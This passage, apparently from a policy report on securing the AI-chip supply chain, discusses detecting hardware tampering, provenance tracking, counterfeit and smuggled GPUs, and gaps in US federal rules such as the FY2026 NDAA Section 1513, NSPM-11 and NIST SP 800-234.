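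A hidden circuit would be easiest to find in an ordinary silicon interposer, which usually has no transistors. Finding one could be harder in CoWoS-L, because the package already contains several small pieces of silicon and an inspector would have to check each one. The attacker would also need to power the circuit without disturbing very fast signals, so this attack takes much more skill than lying about test results.

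Changes to a memory stack may be the hardest to detect. The lowest die in each stack controls the others, and all data entering or leaving the stack passes through it. NVIDIA has the layouts of its own dies but may not have those of the memory maker's dies, so it might need that company's help to check the stack.

Reporting working packages as failures raises the failure count. If 98% of packages normally work, a batch of 10,000 should produce about 200 failures, give or take 30. A packager that reported 300 and sold the extra 100 for $30,000 each could make $3 million. The higher count would stand out, but the packager could blame normal drift in yields. The designer can rule out that explanation by requiring the return of every failed package and reading the ID numbers in each one's dies.

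Planting faulty chips can expose a lazy or dishonest tester. If a test house skips 10% of chips at random, there is a 96% chance that it will pass at least one of 30 planted chips. But even an honest tester would probably miss a well-made hardware Trojan.

All these checks would work in Taiwan as well as in Arizona. Official guidance covers this stage poorly. Rekhi and colleagues leave chips built from several stacked or joined dies to future work, and the NSA's new guidance has a similar gap.

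### Tracking parts

Provenance is the documented history of a part, including who made, packaged, shipped and handled it. The simplest way to track a part is to give it an identifier. A serial number on a label is easy to copy, while one burned into the die is much harder to change. But even a genuine number only identifies the chip, which may still have been altered.

A hardware bill of materials lists the components in a product and who supplied them. If investigators find a bad voltage controller, a data-centre owner can use the list to identify every server that contains one. An inspector can also check a board against the list for extra parts. But the supplier writes the list, and it may leave things out deliberately or not know what its own suppliers did.

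Tamper-evident seals and tracked shipping make it harder to open a box unnoticed. The NSA nevertheless opened and repacked network equipment on its way to customers. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory found ways to defeat more than 200 kinds of seal, mostly with simple tools. Seals work better when the buyer photographs them before shipping and trains staff to look for small differences.

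A factory can prepare for an announced audit, and an auditor who checks only paperwork will miss changes that nobody wrote down, so audits are more useful when visits are a surprise and the auditor chooses the samples. When the servers arrive, the buyer can weigh and photograph the boards, reinstall the firmware and use attestation to check the GPUs.

NIST and the trade association SEMI are working on better chip records. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) lists a project to trace chips from design to use. The project's name, "Phase 0", suggests that it is at an early stage. Better records would help to find the source of a problem, but they can't show that a supplier is honest. Crypto AG's weakened cipher machines, for example, would still have been weak even if their records had been perfect.

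### What counterfeit GPUs show

Forgers have already tested some of these measures. They have rewritten the firmware of old graphics cards so that the cards identify themselves as newer models. The free program GPU-Z has flagged many of these fakes since 2018. Buying from a normal supplier has not guaranteed the contents of the box. In 2025 the American retailer Micro Center found backpacks instead of graphics cards in some boxes of Zotac's RTX 5090.

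These were gaming cards, and the criminals wanted money. Similar fakes should be easier to catch among data-centre GPUs, because they would fail attestation and a simple speed test would expose an older chip. A buyer who accepts obvious fakes is very unlikely to notice tampering. But catching every fake is much weaker evidence that a buyer would notice tampering, since a tampered GPU can be genuine, run at full speed and pass the same checks.

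Smuggling cases show how people get around labels and audits. In December 2025, US prosecutors said that smugglers had replaced NVIDIA's labels on H100 and H200 GPUs with those of an invented company. In March 2026, they alleged that another group had set up non-working replica servers to deceive auditors checking that the real ones had not gone to China. An auditor who had each GPU sign a fresh challenge would have been harder to fool than one who counted boxes and read labels.

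A Defense Department policy requires staff to record every suspected or confirmed counterfeit in reporting systems, including one the department shares with industry. If AI companies reported suspect accelerators in the same way, a buyer that found one could warn the others.

### What US rules require

Three recent federal documents deal with the security of AI systems or the computers that run them, but none requires a private AI company with no government contracts to check where its accelerators came from.

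| Document | What it requires | Who it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act | A security framework, then matching contract rules | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Defense Department | Other AI companies; it does not name chips |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | Baseline AI security practices within 120 days | National security agencies, and contractors through their contracts | Most civilian agencies and private buyers; specific rules for factories, provenance or firmware |
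| NIST SP 800-234 | Nothing new by itself; it adapts existing security controls | Operators of high-performance computers | National security systems, unless officials approve its use; private operators may ignore it |

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop an AI security framework that covers counterfeit parts and deliberate tampering. The framework's strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems. The law sets no deadline for finishing the framework but requires a progress update within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. Its definition of AI technology includes "all associated components" but lists code, model weights and data as examples, so a contractor could argue that it doesn't cover chips. The department must also weigh the security benefits against how much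 the framework would slow AI development.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, is clearer about hardware. It counts chips, servers and accelerators as part of the AI systems that agencies must secure. The 120-day deadline for the practices passed on 3 October, but officials have to review them before publication, so they could exist without being public. The memorandum also tells agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable or substantially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An off switch controlled by an outside body would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

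**SP 800-234** is the most detailed of the three, but it has little guidance on the supply chain. It adapts 60 of NIST's existing security controls to high-performance computers, including those that train AI models (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). The draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), also adapted 60. The draft kept the standard controls for inspecting components and detecting counterfeits, but added no special guidance to any supply-chain control. It left out the "Provenance" control, which is not in the medium-security baseline that NIST started from. An operator that followed the draft would check parts for signs of forgery but would not have to record where each one had been.
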